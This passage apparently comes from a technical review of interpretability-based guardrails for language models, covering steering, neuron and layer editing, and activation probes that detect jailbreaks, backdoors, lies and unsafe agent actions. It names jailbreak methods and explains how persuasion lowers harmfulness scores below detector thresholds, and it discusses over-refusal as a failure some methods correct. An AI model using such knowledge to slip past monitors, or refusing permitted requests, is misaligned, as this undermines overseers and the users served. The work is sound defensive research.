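Suppose a debiased direction does reduce harmful output. Its success still wouldn't prove that it contains only the instruction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different directions produce the same behaviour, so behaviour can't reveal which one represents a concept. For small edits, the output logits $o$ change approximately as

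$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

where $o_0$ is the output without steering, $v$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ its strength. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ give the same output.

Suppose an activation has three numbers and later layers use only the first two. Steering with (2, 0, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (2, 0, 5). If the third number recorded the topic, the second direction would contain topic information but still pass every behavioural test that the first passed.

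This may not matter for a guardrail, since content that no later layer uses can't affect an answer. But $J$ changes with the prompt, so a component with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Leftover topic content could therefore go unnoticed in a benchmark and still affect answers elsewhere. The change in $J$ also weakens Venkatesh and Kurapath's theoretical claim, because their proof treats $J$ as one fixed matrix, although they define two directions as equivalent only if they match on every prompt.

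They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness but not refusal. For each trait they computed the average difference over 50 contrast pairs, then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. They compared the steered texts on 100 prompts using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below 0.2 and so negligible by convention.

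That is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions usually have little effect on a model. Adding a short one to a steering vector should therefore change little, even if only one direction represents the trait. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, three of the ten combinations of trait and model exceeded the threshold of 0.2, and the highest was sentiment in Qwen at 0.291.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the average difference with a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two directions were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet $d$ was only 0.19. They consider this their most striking case of two directions with the same effect. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and two opposed vectors would also give similar texts if neither steered the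 model much. Unsteered scores are needed to rule out weak steering.

The 2026 results are therefore a reason not to infer from lower toxicity that LLMGuardrail's direction is free of the prompt's topic, though they do not show that it contains the topic. A stronger test would measure the topic content directly, for example by checking whether steering changes the subject of answers to neutral questions.

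*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which examines bias in language models that grade answers, makes narrower claims. The researchers first found a direction associated with biased scores. To test whether it was a cause or a by-product, they added it to activations from unbiased cases and subtracted it from biased ones, for three types of bias. Both changes shifted the scores more than rewriting the answer to insert or remove the corresponding bias cue. They conclude that the direction is sufficient to change the scores, but they do not claim that it is the only pathway the model uses. They leave that question to path patching or causal tracing.

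## Guardrails built on traced components

Turning a tracing result into a guardrail requires an edit that works on the traced components. Even if the finished system blocks more attacks, tracing may not have helped, because the same edit might have worked as well on components chosen at random, by probe accuracy or from the middle of the network. In LLMGuardrail, choosing layers by probe accuracy instead of using a fixed set of middle layers lowered toxic output by only 2 to 3 points. For attention heads, by contrast, the effect in one experiment was large with tracing and almost absent without it on two of three tasks.

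### Steering the three layers with the largest effect

Ganguli and Moraffah built the simplest of these defences. They rank a model's layers by the size of the indirect effect and add a steering vector to the residual stream at the top three. The vector pushes activations towards what they call the latent representation of "harmless". Using another language model as the judge, they report that the defence improved refusal of harmful prompts by about 4% and preserved the model's ability to answer harmless ones.

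That is a small gain, and it may be smaller on new prompts, because they measured it on the same modified AdvBench prompts they had used for tracing. They also didn't try the vector at three other layers, or a random vector at the same three, so the experiment provides no evidence that tracing found better layers than guessing would have.

Two details matter for replication. First, Ganguli and Moraffah don't define the "harmless" direction. If it ran from harmful prompts to harmless ones, it would tend to make the model treat a dangerous request as innocent and answer it. The layer-shifting experiment in *SoK* did this deliberately and reversed more than half of the model's decisions. Since refusals increased in Ganguli and Moraffah's experiment, "harmless" probably refers to safe answers. Second, they select the layers whose effects have the highest "magnitude". If that includes negative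 effects, the final layer could qualify, although patching it had moved the output away from the harmless run.

### Steering attention heads for several behaviours at once

Steering a whole layer is harder when a developer wants to change several behaviours, because the vectors can interfere with one another. In *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control* (NeurIPS 2024), Xiao, Wan and colleagues try to avoid this by finding separate attention heads for each behaviour.

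They find the heads by path patching. Unlike ordinary activation patching, their version holds every other component at its value from the original run, so the change in the logits reflects only the patched head's direct contribution. One contrast pair is "How to kill a python process", which a cautious model may refuse, and "How to stop a python process", which it answers. As described, the procedure would miss heads that act mainly by passing information to later heads.

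The edit then maps each selected head's output from an unwanted state to a wanted one. Xiao and colleagues prompt the model towards each of the two opposite behaviours, record the head's outputs, and fit a Gaussian distribution to each group. (They call this a Gaussian mixture model, but they use a single Gaussian per group because extra clusters made little difference.) An output $x_-$ from the unwanted group becomes

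$$x_+ = \Sigma_+^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-^{-1/2}\,(x_- - \mu_-) + \mu_+$$

where $\mu$ is a group's mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance, which describes how the values spread and vary together. Suppose the output is one number, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the unwanted group, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in the wanted group. An output of 3 lies one standard deviation above the unwanted mean, so it moves to one standard deviation above the wanted mean, which is 8. Adding the difference of the means would have given 7. But an output that was already at 6 would move to 14, so the map suits only activations that start in the unwanted group.

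The main experiment tested Llama 2 13B Chat on three behaviours: correcting a false premise in a question, declining to state a preference (for example, between capitalism and socialism), and answering harmless requests that contain alarming words. The comparison method, RepE, is Zou and colleagues' representation engineering. The table gives the share of desirable responses.

| Control | False premise corrected | Preference question declined | Harmless request answered |
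|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.56% | 10.83% | 67% |
| RepE, one behaviour at a time | 90.43% | 39.17% | 95% |
| Sparse Activation Control, one at a time | 89.47% | 62.5% | 96% |
| RepE, all three, averaged directions | 72.59% | 5% | 61% |
| RepE, all three, merged data | 71.08% | 10% | 63% |
| Sparse Activation Control, all three | 86.12% | 53.75% | 88.5% |

Sparse Activation Control and RepE performed similarly when controlling one behaviour at a time, except on preference questions. When controlling all three at once, Sparse Activation Control kept most of its gains, while both versions of RepE ended up worse than no control. This combination is demanding because the model has to refuse more preference questions and fewer harmless requests. Fine-tuning the model on the same small sample improved none of the three behaviours.

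The combined control lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 52.45% to 50.80%, and accuracy on commonsense questions from 62.67% to 60.50%. Safety on 500 plain AdvBench requests fell from 99.42% to 98.26%, so about nine responses were unsafe instead of three. The method is therefore more a way to correct an existing safety system, particularly its over-refusal, than a defence against attacks.

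### Traced heads against random and probe-chosen heads

Xiao and colleagues also steered randomly chosen heads and heads chosen by how accurately a classifier could predict the behaviour from them. This comparison is the clearest test of causal selection among the designs covered here.

| Heads chosen by | False premise corrected | Preference question declined | Harmless request answered |
|---|---|---|---|
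| No control | 76.56% | 10.83% | 67% |
| Probe accuracy | 82.29% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Random choice | 84.68% | 10% | 69% |
| Path patching | 85.17% | 62.5% | 96% |

Tracing clearly mattered for harmless requests. Controlling the traced heads led the model to answer 58 more of the 200 prompts than it did without control, compared with four more for the random heads and one more for the probe-chosen heads. Probe accuracy was again a poor guide to where to intervene. The probe-chosen heads for false premises also overlapped by more than 30% with those for the other tasks, compared with 4% for the traced heads, so they would be less suitable for controlling behaviours separately.

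For false premises, choosing heads by tracing added almost nothing. Random heads produced about 94% of the improvement that traced heads did, a difference of one question out of 209. Xiao and colleagues write that random heads have almost no effect, but in this test they raised the score by 8 points, more than the probe-chosen heads did. The traced heads' score also differs by 4 points between this table and the previous one, far more than their lead over the random heads.

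The result for preference questions is hard to interpret. These questions end with an instruction to answer in one word, and removing it makes the model more neutral, so the tracing contrasts prompts with and without it. The selected heads may therefore respond to the instruction as well as to the request for a preference. Successful responses often began with an apology for being unable to answer in one word. The evaluation identifies refusals by keywords, so it would count such an apology as a refusal even if the model then stated a preference. Some of the rise to 62.5% may reflect objections to the one-word format.

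A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the traced ones. Otherwise, the traced heads might do well because they sit at a useful depth, and a developer could get the same benefit by choosing that depth without tracing heads. The form of the edit also contributed. Even with traced heads, steering along a single principal direction instead of using the Gaussian map reduced performance on preference questions by about 10 points.

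### Following a harmful feature through the network

Editing isolated components can fail if harmful information reaches the output by another route. *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to block the route this information takes, in four steps.

1. Find the layer where the harmful meaning first appears. At each layer, they measure attention between the words that make a prompt harmful and the nouns those words modify. They subtract the change in attention elsewhere between a harmful and a harmless version of the prompt, and choose the first layer where this score peaks.
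2. Find the source neurons. They train a sparse autoencoder on that layer, select features that are more active on harmful prompts, and identify the neurons to which those features correspond most strongly.
3. Trace the path. They set the source neurons to zero and record how much each neuron in later layers changes.
4. Suppress the path. While the model is in use, they rescale the highest-scoring later neurons and leave the rest unchanged.

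The first two steps rely on correlations. The intervention comes in the third, which gives each later neuron $m$ a feature influence score:

$$\mathrm{FIS}(m) = f(m) \cdot \mu(m) \cdot \Delta(m)$$

Here $f$ is how often the neuron is active, $\mu$ is its average activation when active, and $\Delta$ is how much it changes when the source neurons are set to zero. For example, a neuron that is active 80% of the time, with an average activation of 2 and a change of 0.5, scores 0.8. Another that is active 10% of the time, with an average activation of 3 and a change of 2, scores 0.6. The first ranks higher although the source affects the second four times as much. The score therefore favours neurons that are often active regardless of the source, and ordinary tasks may need those too.

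$\Delta$ also measures only the effect of the source on a later neuron, not the effect of that neuron on the answer, so a neuron could score highly and have nothing to do with the harmful output. Shi and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the edit, but they assume that high-scoring neurons contribute to harm, which the score doesn't establish.

The edit multiplies the selected activations by $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ they become zero, so the path carries no signal. Shi and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 2$ for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns an activation of 3 into −3. They describe the method as physically severing the path, but at this setting it reverses the signal. On prompts likely to produce nudity, the generator's output was safe 82.2% of the time without an edit, 92.8% with $\lambda = 1$ and 99.2% with $\lambda = 2$. Shi and colleagues don't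 give the value they used for language models.

### Strong language-model results, with the main controls on images

Shi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct against five attacks. Two were the automated methods GCG and AutoDAN. The other three used ready-made jailbreak templates, a prefilled start to the model's answer, or both. Circuit breakers, one of the baselines, retrain the model's representations, and HumorReject trains the model to deflect harmful requests with humour. The table shows the share of attacks each defence blocked.

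| Defence | Llama 3 8B: average | Llama 3 8B: worst attack | Mistral 7B: average | Mistral 7B: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 2% | 6.6% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 97.4% | 95% | 90.6% | 86% |
| HumorReject | 98.8% | 98% | 96.6% | 95% |
| TraceRouter | 99.6% | 99% | 98.8% | 98% |

These are the highest scores in the comparison, but the lead over HumorReject is only 0.8 points on Llama and 2.2 on Mistral. Accuracy on a short version of the multilingual exam Global-MMLU fell by 0.8 and 0.5 points, so the edited models could still answer general knowledge questions. Shi and colleagues say the method avoids over-refusal, but they support this with sample responses and give no refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

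On language models, they compared suppressing the whole path with suppressing only the source neurons. Suppressing the whole path worked better, but the path includes more neurons in more layers, so the advantage may come from the size of the edit. To test whether the causal selection matters, they would need to rescale an equally large set of random neurons in the same layers. They ran that kind of control only on an image generator.

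The evidence there is much stronger. In Stable Diffusion, suppressing the traced paths raised the share of safe outputs from 82.2% to 99.2%, while suppressing random paths of similar intensity lowered it to 68.7%. Amplifying the traced paths lowered the share to 72.2%, and also made outputs less safe in two other image models. In another comparison, choosing the starting layer by the first peak in the attention score gave 99.2%, while choosing it by the highest peak or by a threshold gave about 64%. Shi and colleagues don't name the model in that comparison, but the 99.2% matches the Stable Diffusion result.

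It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The first step looks for a harmful modifier and the noun it describes, which suits an image prompt better than a jailbreak that hides its request inside a story. The published settings also fit image generation better. The paper's sparse autoencoder has 3,072 features, four times the length of the activations it reads, which implies activations of 768 numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. A developer would need to run the random-path control on a language model before attributing the high scores to the tracing.

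### Changing the weights of traced layers

The defences above edit activations each time the model runs. Tracing can also guide a permanent change to the weights, which adds no computation during use. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduce such a method, called LED, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*. The team includes the three researchers who wrote *SoK* and uses the same kind of layer-removal test as that paper.

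LED takes the layers with the highest counts in that test as its "safety layers". It then looks for "toxic layers" by feeding jailbreak prompts to the intact model and decoding the activation at each layer, as if the model had stopped there. A layer's toxic score is the probability it gives to the harmful answer's token, divided by the probability of its most likely token. A layer counts as toxic if its average score is above 0.5. This threshold is low, since a layer that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4 scores 0.67 even though its most likely token is a refusal.

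Finally, LED trains the safety layers and some additional layers until the toxic layers decode to a safe response. It does not change the toxic layers' weights, because Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove all the harmful knowledge from them.

| Model | Safety layers edited | Additional layers edited | Toxic layers used as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2–6 | 13–15 | 29–31 |
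| Llama 2 7B | 4–6 | 13–15 | 29–31 |

The method worked well against five jailbreak attacks. On Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate fell to 11.3%, and the edited model refused every harmful request made without a jailbreak. On Llama 2 7B, which was already safer, the success rate of every attack fell to nearly 0%. Zhao and colleagues report little loss of helpfulness.

It is uncertain how much of this came from finding the safety layers. LED also edits middle layers, to involve more of the network in the defence, and these make up half of the edited layers in Llama 2 and three of the eight in Mistral. LED did better than LoRA fine-tuning on the same data, but the two methods differ in both their training objective and the weights they change, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing those layers. Applying LED's objective to other early layers, or to the middle layers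 alone, would test that effect. The test matters because Hase and colleagues found that tracing was a poor guide to where a weight edit would succeed in changing a fact.

The removal test may not rank layers reliably either. In *SoK*, layer 2 of Llama 2 7B had the highest count, but LED's top three layers for that model are 4, 5 and 6. Differences in prompts, stopping rules or layer numbering could explain this, but a developer who edits only the top three layers would edit different ones depending on which ranking they followed.

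### Training only the safety neurons

A developer can restrict the change further, to individual neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identifies a sparse set of "safety neurons" and reports that the set is consistent across trials. Using their activations can make an unaligned model safer, but the activations must come from a model that has already had safety training, so the method is better suited to repairing a model when a related safe model exists than to making a first model safe.

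The safety neurons also overlap heavily with neurons important for helpfulness. This could help explain why safety training often makes a model less useful. The overlap also limits how precise a neuron-level edit can be, because suppressing a shared neuron or pushing it towards refusal may affect harmless answers.

*NeST* (2026) trains such neurons for both purposes. It freezes the original weights, groups the selected safety neurons into clusters, and learns one shared update per cluster, which reduces the number of trainable parameters. For 300 selected neurons with 4,096 input weights each, separate updates would need about 1.2 million parameters, while ten clusters would need about 41,000. The training data pair harmful prompts with refusals and benign prompts with helpful answers, to discourage the model from refusing everything.

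After training, *NeST* folds the updates into the weights, which leaves the model's structure and the compute needed to run it unchanged. It stores the list of neurons and clusters separately, so developers can reuse the list to strengthen versions of the model fine-tuned for other purposes. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons, grouped into the same number of clusters, would show how much the selection contributes beyond the training itself.

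### When a random direction works equally well

*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CauTrace, a tool for diagnosing how a model's reasoning goes wrong. CauTrace uses linear probes to score seven "functional states", such as keeping track of rules, committing to an answer and checking that answer. Despite its name, it doesn't locate components by patching them. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues test whether the diagnosis can guide steering.

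The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on 12 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model handled the clean version safely but gave an unsafe answer to the adversarial one. The steering direction strengthened support for the answer, rule tracking, and checking, while weakening early commitment. The researchers added it in three layers around the one that CauTrace had marked as risky, for the first eight tokens of the answer. They then repeated the test with three other directions at the same strength and in the same layers.

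| Steering direction | Adversarial prompts still failing | Clean prompts still handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Matched to the diagnosis | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Reversed | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Matched to the wrong states | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Random | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

All four directions prevented the same number of failures, and the random one did the least damage. The diagnosis therefore gave no advantage in preventing failures, which is the outcome that matters for a guardrail. Every condition used the same three layers, so the test also can't show whether those layers were a good choice.

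The edit may have been too small for its direction to matter. Its length was a quarter of the activation's root-mean-square value, the typical size of a single coordinate. An activation in this model has 3,584 coordinates, so if the steering direction has length 1, the edit is only about 0.4% as long as the activation. The 12 pairs were also ones where the model had failed without steering. Some of those failures were probably close calls, so any slight disturbance could lead the model to refuse in a few of them.

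Ding and colleagues point out that only the matched direction moved their internal measures towards more rule tracking and checking. However, they built the direction from the same states that they measured, so the measures should move somewhat that way whether or not the answers become safer.

Another repair tested with CauTrace doesn't edit activations. When CauTrace flagged a response from Qwen2.5-1.5B as risky, the model wrote a second one under instructions to rebuild the support for its answer, check the rules and verify the answer. Across 200 pairs of reasoning problems, this lowered the failure rate on adversarial prompts from 76% to 71%. A general instruction to review the answer lowered it to 72%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

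## Detecting harm from activations with probes or with causal effects

A guardrail can also detect harm without steering the model's activations, and leave the surrounding system to block the request, stop the agent or pass the case to a stronger check. One method runs the model once and classifies its activations with a probe. Another disturbs the run, for instance by replacing a word of the prompt or skipping a layer, and classifies how much the output changes. The second method is causal in the older sense of the word because it intervenes on every request it examines, but it is much slower and was less accurate in a direct comparison on jailbreaks.

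### How LLMScan builds a causal map

The main example of detection by intervention comes from Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *LLMScan*. Their detector works in five steps:

1. Run the prompt normally. Save some of the attention scores, which record how much each position draws on the others, and the logit of the first answer token.
2. Replace one prompt token with a hyphen, run the model again, and measure the Euclidean distance between the new attention scores and the saved ones. This distance is the token's causal effect. Repeat for every token.
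3. Skip one layer and record how far the logit of the first answer token falls. Repeat for every layer.
4. Combine the effects into a "causal map". Because prompts differ in length, summarise the token effects by five statistics: mean, standard deviation, range, skewness and kurtosis. Keep the layer effects as they are.
5. Pass the map to a small neural network trained on maps from normal and misbehaving runs.

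A model with 32 layers therefore gives the classifier 37 numbers per prompt. For a 100-token prompt, computing them takes one normal run, 100 runs with a token replaced, and 32 runs with a layer skipped. Each run stops at the first answer token, so LLMScan can raise an alarm before the model has written anything.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the maps with the question "What is the capital of the Roman Republic?" When Llama 2 7B answered "Rome", a few layers had much larger effects than the rest. When an added instruction told it to lie and it answered "Paris", the effects were high and fairly even across many layers. The classifier learns to recognise such differences. But only the second prompt contained an instruction to lie, so the lie detector may partly be recognising that instruction, which would not help it detect falsehoods the model produces without being told to.

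The evaluation of LLMScan covered 56 combinations of dataset and model, including lies, jailbreaks, toxic answers and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model). The average AUROC for each kind of misbehaviour was about 0.97 or higher. The jailbreak tests compared LLMScan with RepE, Zou and colleagues' method, which only reads activations. The table gives accuracy over three attacks: AutoDAN, GCG and PAP, which rephrases requests persuasively.

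| Model | LLMScan: average | LLMScan: worst attack | RepE: average | RepE: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.7% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.0% | 97% | 96.0% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 | 98.0% | 95% | 85.7% | 70% |
| Mistral | 97.3% | 95% | 98.7% | 97% |

RepE was more accurate than LLMScan in seven of the twelve comparisons and less accurate in four, with one tie. LLMScan was more consistent, and its accuracy never fell below 95%. LLMScan also scored higher than ONION in every backdoor comparison, but those results are less informative. ONION deletes suspicious words from the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues scored it by how often the attack then failed rather than by how often it detected an attack.

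Layer effects alone usually gave a better detector than token effects alone. GCG was an exception in all four models, which makes sense because a GCG attack depends on its added string of tokens.

### Reading activations beat intervening on jailbreaks

In *SoK*, Zhao and colleagues compared detection by intervention with detection by reading on the same prompts. Jun Sun is an author of both *SoK* and *LLMScan*, so the comparison does not come from critics of the intervention method. They computed five kinds of features and gave each to a neural network with two hidden layers:

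- Per-layer classifiers: at every layer, a logistic regression gives the probability that the model will produce harmful content. These probabilities are the features.
- Distances: at every layer, they compress the activation to fewer dimensions and measure its distance from the average benign prompt and from the average harmful one.
- Layer consistency: the cosine similarity between the average activations of neighbouring layers.
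- Layer removal: the change in the first answer token's logits when they remove one layer, or three in a row.
- Token replacement: the change in the same logits when they replace one prompt token with padding, summarised by the same five statistics as in LLMScan.

The ranges below cover four attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and AmpleGCG, which generates GCG-like suffixes) on Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

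| Features | Intervenes during detection | F1 on jailbreaks | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer classifiers | No | 0.977–0.997 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Distances | No | 0.946–0.992 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Layer consistency | No | 0.746–0.978 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Layer removal | Yes | 0.712–0.923 | 1.92–2.85 |
| Token replacement | Yes | 0.430–0.881 | 2.87–4.37 |

The two best methods were also about 16 to 51 times faster than the two that intervene, depending on the model and the methods compared. In a 32-layer model, layer removal needs 62 extra runs, 32 for single layers and 30 for groups of three. Token replacement needs one extra run for each token in the prompt.

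Half of the test prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Token replacement did worse than this on GCG in all three models, with F1 scores of 0.430, 0.563 and 0.601.

The poor detection of GCG prompts is surprising, because individual tokens matter a lot in them. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each token in turn, at least one replacement stopped the attack for 70% to 76% of successful GCG prompts, compared with 28% to 36% for AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable text. They explain the poor detection by suggesting that statistics over a whole prompt of varying length can hide the effect of a few decisive tokens. However, LLMScan uses the same statistics, and its token effects alone identified GCG prompts almost perfectly. This could be because it measures changes in attention instead of logits, or because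 it trains a separate detector for each attack.

The two best methods do not intervene when they examine a prompt, although Zhao and colleagues describe their features as causal signals. The per-layer classifiers are ordinary probes, and the distances measure only where an activation lies. The evidence therefore favours reading activations over measuring causal effects. Zhao and colleagues recommend the per-layer classifiers and the distances for deployment.

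The benign prompts make the task easier than it would be in use. They came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, while the harmful ones were AdvBench requests wrapped in a jailbreak, so the two groups differ in subject, length and style as well as in harm. A GCG prompt, for example, ends in unreadable characters, and a classifier could score highly just by detecting them. The detectors were trained only on GCG and AutoDAN prompts, and the per-layer classifiers still scored at least 0.983 on PAIR and AmpleGCG, so they had learned more than the quirks of the training attacks. But all four attacks started from AdvBench requests, and the benign prompts always came from Alpaca. A harder test would put harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates.

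The per-layer classifiers raised false alarms even on these easy prompts. They caught every jailbreak, so any shortfall in F1 must come from flagging benign prompts. With equal numbers of jailbreak and benign prompts, an F1 of 0.997 means that they flagged about 0.6% of the benign prompts, and an F1 of 0.977 means about 4.7%.

### Questions that invite false answers

None of the five kinds of features worked on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.476 to 0.698, around or below the 0.667 that flagging every prompt would score. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, token replacement flagged all the TruthfulQA prompts, but its F1 of 0.698 implies that it also flagged about 87% of the benign ones.

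One likely reason is that the per-layer classifiers had learned to predict harmful content, and a question about a common misconception isn't dangerous. Combining features changed the result dramatically:

| Features combined | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement and layer removal | 0.672 | 0.564 | 0.663 |
| Distances and per-layer classifiers | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.753 |
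| All combined | 0.987 | 0.956 | 0.971 |

Adding the other features to the distances and per-layer classifiers raised F1 from 0.753 to 0.971 on Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it slightly on the other two models. The Llama result is the only one in the comparison that suggests interventions can improve detection when added to a good readout.

Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the improvement is so large. On Llama 2 7B, combining two sets of features that are nearly useless separately made detection almost perfect. The features may complement each other, as the paper proposes, or the larger classifier may have learned to distinguish TruthfulQA questions from Alpaca instructions by their style. The labels are also assigned to prompts, whether or not the model answers them falsely, so a score of 0.995 isn't evidence that the detector can tell a false answer from a true one.

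### Latent Guard and the model's view of harm

A probe could detect a harmful request even when the model answers it, if the model's activations still represent the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses this idea to build a detector called Latent Guard. It reads activations only at the last token of the user's instruction, where they cluster by whether the instruction is harmful rather than by whether the model refuses it.

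The researchers first average the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples at every layer. For a new prompt with activation $h^l$ at layer $l$, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}) \right]$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average and $L$ the number of layers. A positive score means harmful. Suppose a model had two layers, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 to the harmful average and 0.5 and 0.6 to the harmless one. The differences are 0.2 and 0, so the score is 0.1 and Latent Guard flags the prompt. It needs no extra run of the model.

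Interventions helped to justify reading activations at that position. Leaving out the formatting tokens after the instruction reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens. The researchers also asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a prompt could cause harm. On harmless prompts, steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Causal analysis can therefore help a developer choose which activations a detector should read, even if the finished detector never changes them.

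The researchers tested Latent Guard on prompts the model had already handled incorrectly. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model (a separate language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe). The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Model and detector | GCG suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak template | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: Llama Guard | 100% | 0% | 76.0% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
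| Llama 2 7B: Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B: Llama Guard | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 8B: Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B: Llama Guard | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2 7B: Latent Guard | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 91.6% | 54.6% |

Latent Guard, built from only 200 examples, did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Its accuracy on harmless requests that the model had refused is especially useful, because developers can't use an ordinary content filter to detect when the model is too cautious. However, these figures don't measure how often Latent Guard would flag everyday requests.

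Persuasion remained difficult to detect. The researchers found that it sometimes turned the harmfulness score negative, which placed the request on the harmless side. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 types of jailbreak on seven models. They report that effective jailbreaks also reduced the activations' similarity to a harmfulness direction in most of the models, but they found no clear relation between the size of the reduction and the success of the jailbreak.

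The two studies can both be right, because a jailbreak may lower the harmfulness score without pushing it below the threshold. A developer who sets the threshold using plain harmful requests may therefore set it too high for jailbroken ones. The two studies' directions may also measure slightly different things. Ball and colleagues took theirs from the last position of the instruction. They acknowledge that activations at the tags closing an instruction are directly related to refusal, so they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over the whole prompt.

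A single average may also cover some harms poorly. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 to those for other risk categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The examples that define "harmful" should therefore include every category the developer wants to catch.

Latent Guard was robust to fine-tuning that was meant to remove refusals and did not target the detector. After training on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models accepted new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

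### One layer, one direction and another meaning of "causal"

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, simplify the readout to a single layer. At each layer, they find the direction that best separates the average activations of safe and unsafe prompts relative to the spread within each group. They keep the layer where this direction gives the highest AUROC on 100 validation prompts, then train a linear probe there. The chosen layer's AUROC was always within 0.015 of the best layer's, so testing every layer in full seems unnecessary.

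With activations from Llama 3.2 3B, the probes scored an F1 of 0.79 to 0.99 across areas such as finance, law and social media. The best guard model tested, Granite Guardian, scored 0.63 to 0.88. On ToxiGen, where much of the toxicity is implicit, the probe scored only 0.74. The comparison with guard models favours the probes, because Ermellino and colleagues trained a new probe for each area on 500 examples from the dataset they tested it on, while the guard models used definitions of "unsafe" learned from other data.

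Harm detection using activations from BERT-base, a small text encoder that doesn't generate answers, reached an F1 of 0.72 to 0.96 in the same areas. Much of what the probes detect is therefore available in the text itself, and a developer can detect it without access to the protected model's activations.

Ermellino and colleagues also present a causal validation of their direction, but it tests only the probe. They take an activation $x$ that the probe has classified as unsafe, subtract $\alpha$ times the unit vector $\hat{w}$ along the probe's weights $w$, and give the result back to the same probe. Since the probe's score is $f(x) = w^{\mathsf{T}}x + b$, the new score is

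$$f(x - \alpha\hat{w}) = f(x) - \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

If $w$ has length 1 and the original score is 3, subtracting $\alpha w$ with $\alpha = 4$ gives −1, so the label must change to "safe". A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to $w$, so subtracting it hardly changes the score. Ermellino and colleagues found this pattern and interpreted it as a near-total reversal of the model's behaviour, but the rest of the model never processed the edited activation. The same arithmetic would hold for a probe trained on random labels. The probes may still be good detectors, since detection doesn't require a causal direction, but the test doesn't justify steering along $w$.

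### Unsafe actions in an agent's run

Monitoring an AI agent is harder because an action can be dangerous without containing any harmful words. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to review an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount. Nothing in the payment call looks harmful, but the user never authorised the payment. Jiao and Anderson call this unsafe tool use and distinguish it from harmful content, which a request or action expresses directly.

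To isolate unsafe tool use, the researchers compared pairs of agent runs with identical messages and an identical final action. The runs differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called, which lacked some information in one version. The output scores of three guard models did no better than chance at identifying the less safe run in each pair. A difference-of-averages direction in the guard models' activations ordered up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and such a direction ordered up to 98% correctly in general-purpose language models. When the researchers made the same change to a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance. This control is stronger than any in the Alpaca comparison because it rules out a detector that responds only to the edited text.

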